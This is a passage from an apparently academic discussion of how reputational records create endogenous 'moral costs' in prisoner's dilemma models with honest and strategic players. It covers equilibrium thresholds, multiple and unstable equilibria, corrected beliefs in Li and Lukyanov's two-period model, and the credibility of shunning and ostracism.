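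Whether the cost is large enough depends on which defections leave a stain. Suppose first that all of them do. A player who defects gains b − 1 today and loses δ/(1 − δ) for certain, so cooperating is at least as good if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1, or δ ≥ (b − 1)/b.

For b = 3, this is the minimum of 2/3 used earlier. Equivalently, a player must expect to last at least b periods.

If only defections against honest partners leave a stain, the defector still gains b − 1 but loses the record only with probability π. The condition is then

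πδ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1, or δ ≥ (b − 1)/(b − 1 + π).

The average career must now last at least 1 + (b − 1)/π periods. The table gives both thresholds for b = 3.

| Which defections leave a stain | Lowest δ that deters defection | Shortest average career |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| Those against honest partners, π = 50% | 0.80 | 5 periods |
| Those against honest partners, π = 2/9 | 0.90 | 10 periods |
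| Those against honest partners, π = 10% | 0.95 | 21 periods |

The third row matches the one-shot worked case with m = 9, where the critical π was (b − 1)/m = 2/9. Substituting δ/(1 − δ) for m in that formula and solving for δ gives the honest-partner threshold.

A cost above b − 1 is thus necessary to deter defection, but not always sufficient. At δ = 0.76 the cost is about 3.17, which exceeds the temptation of 2. But if half the population is honest and only honest victims cause stains, a defector expects to lose only half that cost, about 1.58, and so defects.

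Omitting the gain would distort these thresholds most for players with short careers. With π = 0.5 and b = 3, the uncorrected equation gives a minimum δ of 0.5 instead of 0.8, which means an average career of two periods instead of five. At δ = 0.9, it gives a cost of 12 instead of 9, which lowers the critical share of honest players from 22 to 17 per cent.

### What a clean record is worth to a cheat

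V is the value of a clean record to a player who makes the best use of it, and the best use may be to cheat. Consider the last example again, with δ = 0.76, π = 0.5 and b = 3. A single player who defects in every match, while all others cooperate, earns 3 each time until an honest partner turns up. The value of the record to this player satisfies

V = 3 + 0.76 × 0.5 × V,

so V is about 4.84. A player who always cooperates gets only 4.17. The defector also stands to lose more from a stain, 3.68 against 3.17, because the record gives access to victims. The player defects all the same, since the chance of a stain is only one in two and half of 3.68 is less than the gain of 2.

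At δ = 0.8, cooperating and habitually defecting are equally good. The cooperator's record is worth 1/0.2 = 5, and the habitual defector's is worth 3/0.6 = 5. This comparison of lifetime payoffs confirms the threshold in the table, which came from considering a single deviation.

In the two-period model, strategic players can use a clean record in old age only to cheat. The record is then worth bq, the expected gain from exploiting a trusting young partner. The early version of the paper accordingly explains that young players may refrain from cheating in order to "preserve future opportunities for exploitation". A moral cost with this origin can produce the same behaviour as guilt in the current match, but it has little to do with conscience, because the player may be waiting for a more profitable chance to cheat.

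### Why the cost is not a constant

A modeller who assumes a moral cost m usually gives every player the same value. A cost that comes from reputation varies between players and changes with other people's behaviour. To see how much, we set b = 3, δ = 0.9 and π = 0.5 and keep Lukyanov and Li's marking rule. We also assume that half of strategic partners cooperate, that every partner has a clean record, and that none of these numbers changes over time.

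A player who always cooperates meets a cooperative partner in three matches out of four and a defector in the fourth. The average payoff per match is 0.75 − 0.25ℓ, so the record is worth ten times that, or 7.5 − 2.5ℓ. A player who always defects earns 3 in three matches out of four, an average of 2.25, and keeps a clean record only if the partner is strategic. The record is then worth 2.25/(1 − 0.45), or about 4.09, regardless of the exploitation loss ℓ. Cooperating is better up to ℓ = 1.36, where the two values are equal.

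The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p. Each entry is the endogenous moral cost δV for a player with the given exploitation loss.

| Share of strategic partners who cooperate | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Half | 6.75 | 5.63 | 4.50 | 3.68 (defects) |
| None | 4.50 | 2.45 (defects) | 2.45 (defects) | 2.45 (defects) |

In the second row, the cost falls as ℓ rises because a player who loses more when exploited gains less from a lifetime of cooperation. Players with high losses are therefore harder to deter from defecting, both because cooperating today is riskier for them and because the future cooperation they would be protecting is worth less to them. A model with a constant m includes only the first reason.

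The difference can be large. If an economist measured a cost of 6.75 for a player with no exploitation loss and used it for everyone, the one-shot formula would give a cutoff of 7.5, when the true cutoff is 1.36. The formula gives the right answer if V is the value for the player at the cutoff. That value is 4.09, so the cost is 3.68 and the formula gives 1.36.

A single cutoff still exists even though the cost depends on ℓ. A higher ℓ lowers the payoff from cooperating today and never raises the value of the future, so the net advantage of cooperating always falls as ℓ rises. If the cost rose with ℓ, some players with high losses might cooperate while players with lower losses defected, and a single cutoff would no longer describe the strategy.

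Each column shows how the cost depends on other people's behaviour. For a player with ℓ = 0.5, the cost is 9 if all strategic partners cooperate, 5.63 if half do and 2.45 if none do, because a good name is worth less in a population that rarely rewards it. In the one-shot game, more cooperation by others changed the stakes of the current match but did not change m. Here it also raises the cost of a stain, which gives players another reason to cooperate when others do. Finding which combinations of behaviour and cost can persist requires an equilibrium analysis, since p itself depends on players who are all making this calculation.

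The honest share, π, also affects the cost. If no strategic partner cooperates, a player with ℓ = 0 who cooperates gets an average payoff of π per match, and the cost at δ = 0.9 is 9π. If π rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the cost doubles from 2.7 to 5.4. The chance of incurring it also doubles, so the expected loss from defecting rises fourfold, from 0.81 to 3.24. With m fixed at 2.7, the expected loss would rise only to 1.62. An analysis that holds m constant can therefore understate how much honest people discourage others from cheating.

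The threshold for δ is less sensitive to other players. With π = 0.5 and b = 3, no strategic player cooperates at any δ below 0.8, regardless of how many strategic partners cooperate. More cooperative partners make a clean record more valuable, but they also give a player more people to exploit today, and under the honest-partner rule the two effects on this threshold cancel out. Above 0.8, the number of cooperative partners helps determine how many players cooperate.

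### Age and reputation

In Equation 5.3, the cost can also change over a player's life. In the original, the left-hand side is V(π_t; ℓ), where π_t is the player's own reputation at age t, and V′ is V(π_{t+1}; ℓ). If some strategic players defect against honest partners and get stained records, the players who still have clean records after many matches are more likely to be honest. Their reputation therefore rises with age, which may make partners more willing to cooperate with them.

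The equation needs a second, smaller correction to include this effect. Lukyanov and Li make the probability p depend on the partner's reputation, π_τ, where τ is the partner's age. But a partner deciding whether to cooperate cares about the player's reputation, π_t, so p should depend at least on π_t. Otherwise the player's reputation affects how partners treat them only through the difference between a clean record and a stained one.

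An example suggests how the cost might grow. Suppose a player has ℓ = 0.5, again with δ = 0.9 and π = 0.5. Half of strategic partners cooperate with this player in each of the first three periods, and all of them do so from the fourth period on. The cost of a stain is then about 8.4 in the first period, 8.7 in the second and 9 from the third on. Newcomers thus have slightly less to lose than established players. The difference is small here because newcomers expect the better treatment soon.

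An approaching exit has a much stronger effect. In the two-period model with δ = 1, b = 3 and q = 0.8, a young player risks 2.4 by exploiting an honest partner, which is enough to outweigh the gain of 2 if the partner is certainly honest. An old player risks nothing. The same person's moral cost of exploiting an equally honest partner therefore falls from 2.4 to zero between the two periods, which would not normally happen if the cost came from conscience.

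### A value function for the simple case

Under the simpler rules chosen earlier, a clean record is worth the same at every age, and V depends only on ℓ and what others do. We still have to change two features of equation 5.3.

First, a player does not know in advance whom they will meet, so V′ must average over possible partners, including stained ones. Against a stained partner, the player defects, earns zero and keeps a clean record. If a share c of partners are clean and all of those cooperate, a cooperator's record is worth c/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and one partner in six stained, the cost of a stain falls from 9 to 7.5, because a clean record does not help against a stained partner.

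Second, under the simple marking rule, exploiting a strategic cooperator also leaves a stain. Now let q stand for the probability that a clean partner cooperates, which is π + (1 − π)p. The value function becomes

V(ℓ) = (1 − c)δV(ℓ) + c × max{q − (1 − q)ℓ + δV(ℓ), qb + δ(1 − q)V(ℓ)}.

The rearrangement used earlier turns the value of defecting into q(b − δV) + δV. The cost is still δV, but it now applies to every cooperator and not only to honest ones. The cutoff is

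x = q(1 + δV − b)/(1 − q),

with V again taken at the cutoff. The requirement that δV exceed b − 1 now does more than it did under the honest-partner rule. If it holds for a player with no exploitation loss, that player cooperates for any positive q, because whenever there is something to gain by defecting there is also a stain to fear.

In the example with π = 0.5, p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and all partners clean, q is 0.75 and the cutoff rises from 1.36 to 1.84. A habitual defector now keeps a clean record in only one match out of four, so the record is worth 2.90 to them and the loss from a stain is 2.61. More players cooperate even though this loss is smaller than the 3.68 under the honest-partner rule, because a stain now follows three defections in four instead of two.

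## Solving for beliefs and behaviour together

The cutoffs of 1.36 and 1.84 in the last examples depend on the assumption that half of all strategic partners cooperate. Finding an equilibrium requires solving for that share instead, and players' beliefs about clean partners must also be correct.

### What equation 5.3 leaves open

Equation 5.3 compares cooperation and defection for a player of age t who has just met a clean partner of age τ. Lukyanov and Li leave three parts of it unspecified.

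One is the mix of partners' ages and records that V′ averages over. In a steady state where players survive each period with probability s, a share (1 − s)s^τ of them have age τ. At s = 0.8, 20 per cent are newcomers, 16 per cent have survived one period and 13 per cent have survived two. Some players in each age group also have stains. The steady state simplifies this average. As Pei explains, the mix of records stays constant, so players do not have to infer from their current partner's record how common such records are.

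The equation also lacks a rule linking reputation π_t to π_{t+1} and a formula for p(π_τ), the probability that a strategic partner of age τ cooperates. This probability should equal the share of clean strategic partners whose exploitation losses lie below the cutoff. But players can find the cutoff only by comparing the two entries in the equation, and that comparison requires p.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) deals with a similar circularity by defining an equilibrium as a strategy together with a steady-state mix of records. The strategy must be the best one given that mix and must also produce it. In that model, universal defection is always an equilibrium. Honest players can change this because they always cooperate with clean partners, so a clean record keeps some value even if no strategic player cooperates.

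### What a clean record reveals

Let d be the chance that a strategic player with a clean record gets a stain this period. Honest players never get one. If a clean player starts the period with reputation π and is still clean at the end of it, Bayes' rule gives the new reputation as

π′ = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − d)).

The numerator is the honest share, and the denominator adds the strategic players who have stayed clean. For example, if half of 1,000 newcomers are honest and d = 0.2, 100 of the 500 strategic players get stains in the first period. Of the 900 players who are still clean, 500 are honest, so reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.556. In the second period, a fifth of the 400 still-clean strategic players get stains, which leaves 820 clean players and a reputation of 0.610. After ten periods, reputation would be about 0.90. Some players also leave the game, but this does not affect the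 proportions because honest and strategic players leave at the same rate.

If all strategic players cooperate, d is zero and reputations never change, but a clean record is still valuable because partners would shun a player without one.

A constant d does not quite fit Lukyanov and Li's model, because each player keeps the same exploitation loss for life. If the cutoff does not change, the same strategic players defect every time, and only they get stains. As they drop out of the clean group, d falls. Suppose 40 per cent of strategic newcomers are habitual defectors, and half of the defectors who are still clean get a stain each period. Then d is again 0.2 in the first period, but reputation rises more slowly after that and levels off.

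| Periods completed | Clean honest players | Clean strategic cooperators | Clean habitual defectors | Reputation | Chance that a clean player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 56% | 89% |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 50 | 59% | 94% |
| Many | 500 | 300 | 0 | 62.5% | 100% |

A clean record shows that its owner is probably not a habitual defector, which is enough for a partner worried about exploitation. It never shows that the owner is honest, however long it lasts, because strategic players with small losses behave the same way.

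The table also shows why p has to depend on the partner's record and age. In this example, 60 per cent of all strategic players cooperate, but 86 per cent of those who are still clean after two periods do. Applying the 60 per cent figure to experienced clean partners would overstate the risk of cooperating with them.

### A procedure for finding equilibria

The cutoff, the mix of records and the value function depend on one another, so the usual method is to guess one and correct the guess.

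1. Guess the cutoff. If players see only records, a single number is enough. If they also see ages, each combination of the two players' ages needs its own cutoff.
2. Use the cutoff to work out how quickly strategic players get stains. This gives the steady-state shares of clean and stained players, the reputation of a clean player and the probability p.
3. Hold these numbers fixed and solve for V at each exploitation loss. Start from any values, put them into the right-hand side of the value function, and use the results as the next values. Each round reduces the largest error at least to a fraction δ of what it was, so at δ = 0.82 about 24 rounds remove 99 per cent of it.
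4. Find the loss at which cooperating and defecting are equally good. This is the new cutoff.
5. Return to step 2 with the new cutoff, and stop when it no longer changes.

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, justify a procedure of this kind for games with very many players. In a mean field equilibrium, each player treats the distribution of other players' states as fixed and plays a best response to it, and these responses together reproduce that distribution. They study games in which a higher state is more rewarding to a player when other players' states are higher, as when better security on other people's computers makes it more worthwhile to protect one's own. Among the equilibria in which players in higher states take higher actions, repeated best responses reach the smallest if everyone begins in the lowest state and the largest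 if everyone begins in the highest. Running the procedure from both starting points therefore shows whether there is more than one equilibrium of that kind.

The prisoner's dilemma with honest players doesn't always have this property. In the one-shot game with b = 3, m = 9 and π at 10 per cent, cooperation by some strategic players discourages others, and about 29 per cent cooperate in the only equilibrium. If nobody is expected to cooperate, the best response is a cutoff of 0.78, but if 78 per cent are expected to cooperate, the best response is a cutoff of zero. Simple repetition therefore alternates between these two values forever and never reaches the equilibrium. Moving the guess only part of the way towards the new cutoff, for example a quarter, solves this problem.

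Repeated best responses can miss equilibria even when they converge. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, point out that this kind of iteration can reach only stable equilibria, meaning those it returns to after a small disturbance. They studied two firms that decide when to enter and leave a market. For each of 100 million combinations of parameters, they searched for equilibria by running Newton's method, a way of solving equations that can also find unstable equilibria, from 5,000 starting points. They found a single equilibrium in 96.7 per cent of cases and three in almost all the others. Where there was more than one, usually two were stable and one was unstable.

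Blevins and Jeong warn that even a search on this scale may not find every equilibrium. Their percentages apply only to their own market game and the parameter range they chose, so they don't show how often reputation games have several equilibria. But their warning about estimation also applies to reputation games. When they simulated data from a stable equilibrium and estimated the parameters with a method that assumed a single equilibrium, the method sometimes converged to the unstable one.

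With a single cutoff, a modeller only needs to calculate the best-response cutoff for every guess on a fine grid, look for where the guess and the best response are equal, and then check both ends of the range. This avoids the need for thousands of starting points.

### Three moral costs from the same parameters

A simplified example shows why this check is necessary. Let b = 3 and δ = 0.82, so the average career lasts about 5.6 periods if players discount only for the risk of leaving. Exploitation losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with a cutoff of x, a share x of strategic players cooperate. Only defections against honest partners leave stains. To keep the algebra short, suppose for now that π stays at 0.5 and that players never meet stained partners.

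Consider the player whose loss is exactly x. If this player always cooperates, the average payoff per match is

0.5 + 0.5x − 0.5(1 − x)x = 0.5(1 + x²).

Dividing by 1 − δ = 0.18 gives a lifetime value of 2.778(1 + x²). If the player always defects, the average payoff is 3(0.5 + 0.5x), and the record stays clean with probability one half. Dividing this payoff by 1 − 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59 gives a lifetime value of 2.542(1 + x).

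In an interior equilibrium, the player at the cutoff must be indifferent, so these two values must be equal. The resulting quadratic has two solutions between 0 and 1. Full cooperation is also an equilibrium, since at x = 1 cooperating is worth 5.56 and defecting 5.08. Universal defection by strategic players is not an equilibrium, because a player with a loss close to zero would get 2.78 by cooperating and 2.54 by defecting.

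| Strategic players who cooperate (x) | All players who cooperate | Moral cost δV at the cutoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2.3 | Yes |
| 81% | 91% | 3.8 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 4.6 | Yes |

The parameters are identical in all three rows. The cost differs only because the amount of cooperation does.

Stability is easiest to see by following the procedure. If players expect a share x of strategic partners to cooperate, the best-response cutoff is

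0.0847 × (1 + x)/(1 − x),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose they expect 80 per cent. The best response is then 76 per cent, the best response to that is 63 per cent, and the sequence falls to 10 per cent. If they expect 82 per cent, the next values are 86 and then 100 per cent. The equilibrium at 81 per cent is therefore a tipping point between the other two. A real population is unlikely to stay there, although a calculation that simply solves the equation will report it as readily as the others.

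With a fixed moral cost of m = 2.3 and the same b and π, the one-shot game's only equilibrium has about 10 per cent cooperation among strategic players. If m is 4 or more, the only equilibrium is full cooperation. An economist who assumed a fixed moral cost and saw 10 per cent cooperation in one town and 100 per cent in another would therefore conclude that people in the second town had stronger consciences. In the reputational model, the two towns can have the same people, payoffs and career lengths, and differ only in what everyone expects.

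Lukyanov and Li show that their one-shot game, where the cost is fixed, can also have several equilibria, but only if some players have exploitation losses above b − 1. Players with large losses care a lot about whether their partner will cooperate, so they want to do what others do. In the paper's illustration, m = 50, b = 3 and losses range up to 8. If π is 5 per cent, the share of strategic players who cooperate can be about 35, 90 or 100 per cent. In the reputational example, no loss exceeds 1, which is below b − 1 = 2. The three equilibria there arise instead because the cost itself rises with cooperation.

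### Putting the stained players back

The example overstated the risk of cooperating because it ignored stained partners. Habitual defectors meet an honest partner in half of their matches, so in a steady state with s = 0.82, only 0.18/0.59, or 31 per cent, of them still have clean records. Honest players and cooperative strategic players all stay clean. A clean player therefore meets cooperative partners as often as before, but meets defectors with clean records only 31 per cent as often. The other defectors are visibly stained, and a match with one of them gives a payoff of zero instead of −ℓ.

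This makes a lifetime of cooperation more valuable but does not change the value of habitual defection. At δ = 0.82, the best-response cutoff becomes 0.278 × (1 + x)/(1 − x). If players start by expecting no cooperation, the cutoff rises to 28 per cent, then 49, 81 and 100. The equilibria at 10 and 81 per cent disappear. The next table gives the equilibrium values of x for several discount factors, assuming that players see records but not ages.

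| Effective discount factor (δ) | Ignoring stained partners | Including stained partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.05, 0.91 and 1 | 0.20, 0.67 and 1 |
| 0.82 | 0.10, 0.81 and 1 | 1 only |
| 0.83 | 0.19, 0.68 and 1 | 1 only |
| 0.85 | 1 only | 1 only |

So several equilibria are a real problem, but a less common one than the simplified example suggests. With stained partners included, three equilibria exist only for δ between 0.80 and about 0.813. At δ = 0.81, the same parameters give moral costs of about 2.4, 3.4 and 4.3, one for each equilibrium. Below 0.80, no strategic player cooperates, as the threshold for π = 0.5 in the previous section implies.

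The table also shows that equilibria can move in opposite directions. As δ rises from 0.81 to 0.83 in the middle column, the lowest equilibrium rises from 5 to 19 per cent, while the tipping point falls from 91 to 68 per cent. Adlakha and Johari prove for their class of games that a favourable change in a parameter never lowers the smallest or the largest equilibrium, but their result doesn't cover the equilibria in between. In this example, the fall in the tipping point favours cooperation, because fewer people have to be expected to cooperate before everyone does.

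### A model with an exact solution

Li and Lukyanov faced this problem of interpretation in their two-period model. The model has two large groups. In each period, young players from one group meet old players from the other, and every player has one match when young and one when old. Exploitation losses are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the basic version has no discounting.

Strategic old players always defect, so the only real decision is whether a strategic young player cooperates with a clean old partner. That partner will cooperate only if honest. For a young player, a rule that marks defections against any cooperator therefore has the same effect as one that marks only defections against honest partners, and there is no need to tell honest cooperators from strategic ones.

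As before, a clean record in old age is worth b times the share of young players who cooperate. If the cutoff is x, that share is π + (1 − π)x, so the moral cost of defecting when young is

b(π + (1 − π)x).

Let b = 3, so the immediate gain from exploiting an honest partner is 2. At π = 0.55, the cost is 1.65 if no strategic player cooperates and 3 if all of them do. The gain lies between these two costs, so both patterns of behaviour can be self-confirming.

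Universal defection by strategic players is an equilibrium if bπ is at most b − 1, or π is at most 2/3. Universal cooperation is an equilibrium if even a player with a loss of 1 is willing to cooperate. Against an honest partner, this player gives up 2 today to keep a record worth 3, for a net gain of 1, but the player loses 1 against a strategic old partner, so cooperating is worthwhile if π is at least 1/2. When π is between 1/2 and 2/3, both equilibria exist, along with a third in which only some strategic players cooperate.

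To find this third equilibrium, a young player needs to know how likely a clean old partner is to be honest. The 2025 versions used π, the honest share of the whole population. But some strategic players have acquired stains by old age. A share 1 − x of them defected when young, and a fraction π of those met an honest partner. The proportion of strategic old players who are still clean is therefore 1 − π(1 − x), and the chance that a clean old partner is honest is

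h = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − π(1 − x))).

This is the updating rule from before, with d = π(1 − x). At π = 0.55 and x = 0.45, h is 0.64 instead of 0.55. The revised version, which RePEc dates to July 2026, uses corrected beliefs of this kind. The condition for an interior cutoff becomes a quadratic:

π[1 − b + b(π + (1 − π)x)] = (1 − π)x[1 − π(1 − x)].

Removing the last bracketed term gives the 2025 equation. The left-hand side is the net gain from cooperating with honest partners, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from cooperating with strategic partners whose reputations are still clean.

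| Honest share (π) | Interior cutoff with 2025 beliefs | Interior cutoff with corrected beliefs | Young players who cooperate, corrected | Moral cost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 75% | 2.26 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 70% | 2.09 |
| 65% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 67% | 2.01 |

The correction changes only the interior equilibrium. At full cooperation nobody has a stain, so there is nothing to correct. Under universal defection, the cost is less than the gain from exploiting an honest partner, so a better chance of meeting one gives a strategic player no reason to cooperate.

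### Does honesty backfire?

In both columns the interior cutoff falls as the honest share rises. With corrected beliefs, raising π from 55 to 60 per cent lowers the cutoff from 0.45 to 0.24. Cooperation among all young players also falls, from 75 to 70 per cent, even though more of them are honest. In the 2025 versions of the paper, Li and Lukyanov presented this as honesty backfiring when the temptation to defect is large.

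Their first version made a slightly different argument, suggesting that after a small rise in π, players might come to expect defection and switch from the cooperative equilibrium to the defecting one. They might, but the rise in π would not cause the switch. With b = 3, universal defection by strategic players is the only equilibrium when π is below 1/2. As honesty increases, the cooperative equilibrium appears at π = 1/2 and the defecting one disappears at π = 2/3.

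The argument from the falling cutoff is more precise, but it fails because, as in the repeated example, the interior equilibrium is unstable. Suppose that young players expect 30 per cent of strategic players to cooperate. At π = 0.55, this is below the tipping point of 45 per cent. The best response is a cutoff of 0.11, and after that no strategic player cooperates. At π = 0.60, the same expectation is above the tipping point of 24 per cent. The best response is now 0.41, and repeated best responses lead to full cooperation. The additional honest players therefore change the eventual outcome from defection to cooperation.

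The revision accordingly describes the interior branch as a coordination threshold that moves as π changes. The formula that made honesty look harmful is still broadly right, in that a larger honest share lowers this threshold, but its interpretation has changed. This is not only because of the corrected beliefs, since the interior equilibrium was already unstable under the 2025 beliefs. At π = 0.55, the correction reduces the share of strategic players who must cooperate before the process tips towards full cooperation from 66 to 45 per cent. Young players can be more trusting than the 2025 calculation implied because many of the strategic players who defected in youth now have stains.

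When a population has only one equilibrium, more honesty raises the equilibrium cutoff, as one would expect. With b = 1.5 and corrected beliefs, the cutoff rises from 0.41 to 0.72 as π goes from 40 to 45 per cent. This equilibrium is stable, so it is a reasonable prediction of behaviour. At π = 40 per cent, the 2025 beliefs would have given a cutoff of only 0.17, so the correction more than doubles the predicted share of strategic players who cooperate.

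This analysis doesn't determine which stable equilibrium a population with b = 3 will reach. Following best responses from a starting expectation is a convenient way to classify equilibria, but the theory doesn't supply that expectation, and real players may learn in other ways. Li and Lukyanov's revision includes an extreme case in which players judge each action by its worst possible result. Cooperating could bring a loss now and nothing later, while defecting never yields less than zero. Strategic cooperation therefore disappears, because a moral cost that comes from reputation deters only people who expect others to reward a clean record.

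### Discounting in the two-period model

The basic two-period model weights payoffs in youth and old age equally. If players discount old-age payoffs by a factor δ, the later loss from defecting becomes δb(π + (1 − π)x), while the gain from exploiting an honest partner today remains b − 1. Even if every young player cooperates, the loss exceeds the gain only when δ is above (b − 1)/b, which is 2/3 for b = 3. Below that value, no strategic player cooperates at any π.

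Above it, discounting raises the honest share that each equilibrium requires. Full cooperation is possible if π is at least 1/(2 − b(1 − δ)). Universal defection by strategic players remains an equilibrium until π exceeds (b − 1)/(δb). For b = 3, these formulas give the following limits.

| Effective discount factor (δ) | Full cooperation becomes possible at | Universal defection stops being an equilibrium above |
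|---|---|---|
| 1 | π = 50% | π = 67% |
| 0.9 | π = 59% | π = 74% |
| 0.8 | π = 71% | π = 83% |

A 2025 version took the shortcut of replacing b with δb throughout, which implies that full cooperation is possible whenever π is at least 50 per cent, however low δ is. In the correct calculation, a population with 60 per cent honest players could sustain full cooperation at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.8 all its strategic players would defect.

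## Making the threat of shunning credible

In all these calculations, a player with a stain lost all future gains from cooperation because every later partner defected. Those partners follow their own rules or pursue their own payoffs, so the modeller has to show that they would defect. This requires separate arguments for honest and strategic partners.

### What a stained player can still earn

The honest players in Lukyanov and Li's one-shot game always cooperate. That rule conflicts with equation 5.3, which assumes that a stained player earns nothing. If honest players cooperate with everyone, a stained player can keep exploiting them. Strategic partners defect, so the stained player gets b with probability π and zero otherwise. Over a lifetime this comes to

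πb/(1 − δ).

With π = 0.5, b = 3 and δ = 0.9, a stained player earns 15, while a player who always cooperates and stays clean earns at most 10. A clean player who defects today and exploits honest partners afterwards gets 3 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.5, so the threat of a stain no longer deters defection.

Suppose that a defection against any cooperator leaves a stain and that all clean players cooperate with one another. Staying clean is then at least as good as cheating if

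1/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δπb/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (b − 1)/(b(1 − π)).

The table compares this threshold, for b = 3, with the one that applies when honest players shun.

| Honest share (π) | Lowest δ if honest players shun stained partners | Lowest δ if honest players always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| One third or more | 0.67 | None is high enough |

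In the last column, a larger share of honest players makes cheating safer because a known cheat has more people to exploit. Equation 5.3 therefore needs the exception for stained partners from Li and Lukyanov's later model. The exception seems a fair description of honesty, since refusing to trust a known cheat is not cheating.

The threat of shunning can still work if some players are lenient. At δ = 0.9 and b = 3, clean players still cooperate if no more than 26 per cent of all partners keep cooperating with stained players. If half the population is honest, about half of the honest players can be that lenient.

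### Why strategic partners shun

A player with a permanent stain has no record left to protect and so defects. A strategic partner who expects this gets −ℓ by cooperating and zero by defecting. If defecting leaves the partner's own record clean, the partner's future payoffs are the same either way, so defecting is better by ℓ. The partner therefore shuns the stained player out of self-interest. The two players could not do better by agreeing to cooperate, because the stained player would break the agreement.

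If defecting against a stained player also left a stain, the stained player's partner would save ℓ by defecting but lose δV′. In the example where a clean record is worth 10 and losing it lowers a player's payoff by 9, a player whose exploitation loss is at most 1 would rather be exploited than lose the record. Nobody would shun stained players, so a stain would have no consequences and would no longer deter defection.

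The record must therefore distinguish exploitation from defection that carries out a punishment, which Clark and colleagues call justified defection. If stained players always defect, recording both players' actions is enough, because a cheat defects against a cooperator, while a punisher and a stained player both defect. Clark and colleagues prove that such a record can support almost complete cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if players live long and errors are rare. In their proof's strategy, players keep their good standing only if all their recorded matches ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A victim who cooperated with a defector therefore loses good standing along with the cheat, but would keep it under the simple marking rule chosen earlier.

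A record of a player's own actions does not distinguish defecting against a clean partner from shunning a stained one, so both lead to the same future loss, P. A player cooperates with a clean partner if P is at least b − 1, and shuns a stained one if P is at most ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if ℓ is at least b − 1. With b = 3 and exploitation losses ℓ between 0 and 1, P would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible.

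Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, state a similar pair of conditions for the donation game, in which one player can pay a cost to help another. The gain in reputation from helping a good person must exceed the cost, and the gain from helping a bad person must be less than the cost. A rule that scores only the donor's action cannot meet both conditions, because the cost and the gain are then the same whoever the recipient is. The second condition is fairly mild, since observers don't have to condemn people who help the bad, as long as they give them too little credit to make helping worthwhile.

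The requirement ℓ > b − 1 matches the limit Heller and Mohlin found for records of this kind. Clark and colleagues' corresponding result is stricter. With b = 3, their model has no cooperation unless the exploitation loss, which is the same for everyone, is above 6. Punishers get bad marks too, and cooperation can collapse if too many players have records at which they always defect. To prevent this, some players must have records at which they cooperate even with partners who will defect.

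The problem largely disappears if players can refuse to deal. Suppose that a refusal gives both players zero and goes unrecorded, while every defection is recorded. Refusing a partner who has a recorded defection avoids the loss of ℓ, but refusing one with a clean record forgoes a payoff of 1, so nobody can use refusals as a cover for cheating. The record then needs to show only the player's own actions, and cooperation no longer depends on ℓ being large.

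Clark and colleagues connect this result to a dispute about human cooperation. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, among others, have argued that self-interest alone cannot explain how people enforce cooperation, partly because observers struggle to tell punishment from cheating. Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala reply that people mostly just avoid cheats. The result favours Baumard and Guala in markets where people can walk away, and weakens the case for assuming a moral motive there.

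Observers may also need to judge people who fail to shun. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others, across prisoner's dilemmas and two other families of games. In every combination that was highly stable and highly cooperative, players in good standing cooperated with others in good standing and defected against those in bad standing, and observers approved of exactly the people who followed the acting rule.

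One of the other families is the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. If observers in this game praise people for cooperating with the bad, unconditional cooperators can spread through the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators lose ℓ whenever they meet a stained partner who defects. But if ℓ is 0.5 and only one partner in a hundred is stained, they lose 0.005 per match on average. They therefore gain little by becoming more selective, even though deterrence fails if too many people cooperate unconditionally.

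### Expelling a useful member

Players lose nothing by shunning someone who is certain to defect, because a match with that person has nothing to offer. But a group can lose by expelling an offender, who may be a good worker. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) study this harder case in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, which Lukyanov and Li cite when they suggest that the moral cost might stand for the damage to a reputation. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open with a parable about a tribe that hunts together. A man who skipped the hunt argues that everyone will eat better if the tribe forgives him and keeps him as a hunter. The tribe expels him anyway, and the model explains why this can be rational.

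Members of the group share their output equally, and each member who cooperates bears a personal cost. The numbers printed in the online copy do not make a prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner cooperates would get 15 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Defecting becomes tempting if cooperating costs 15 and each of two members receives, before that cost, 24 when both cooperate and 12 when only one does. A member working alone produces 16.

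| Situation | Payoff for the round |
|---|---|
| Both members cooperate | 9 each |
| One cooperates and the other defects | −3 for the cooperator, 12 for the defector |
| Both defect | 0 each |
| One member works alone | 1 |
| A player is outside the group | −20 |

Expelling a partner also hurts the member who does it, because they get 1 from working alone instead of 9 from working together.

Each round has two phases. In the ostracism phase, any member can expel any other with a single vote, which Hirshleifer and Rasmusen call a blackball. In the dilemma phase, the remaining members choose whether to cooperate. Expulsion lasts for one round, and the expelled player also misses the next vote.

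Under a strategy called Banishment, members cooperate in every round except the last and blackball anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Expelling someone without cause or failing to expel an offender also breaks the rules. A member who has just broken one of these voting rules defects in the dilemma phase that follows, because they will be expelled anyway.

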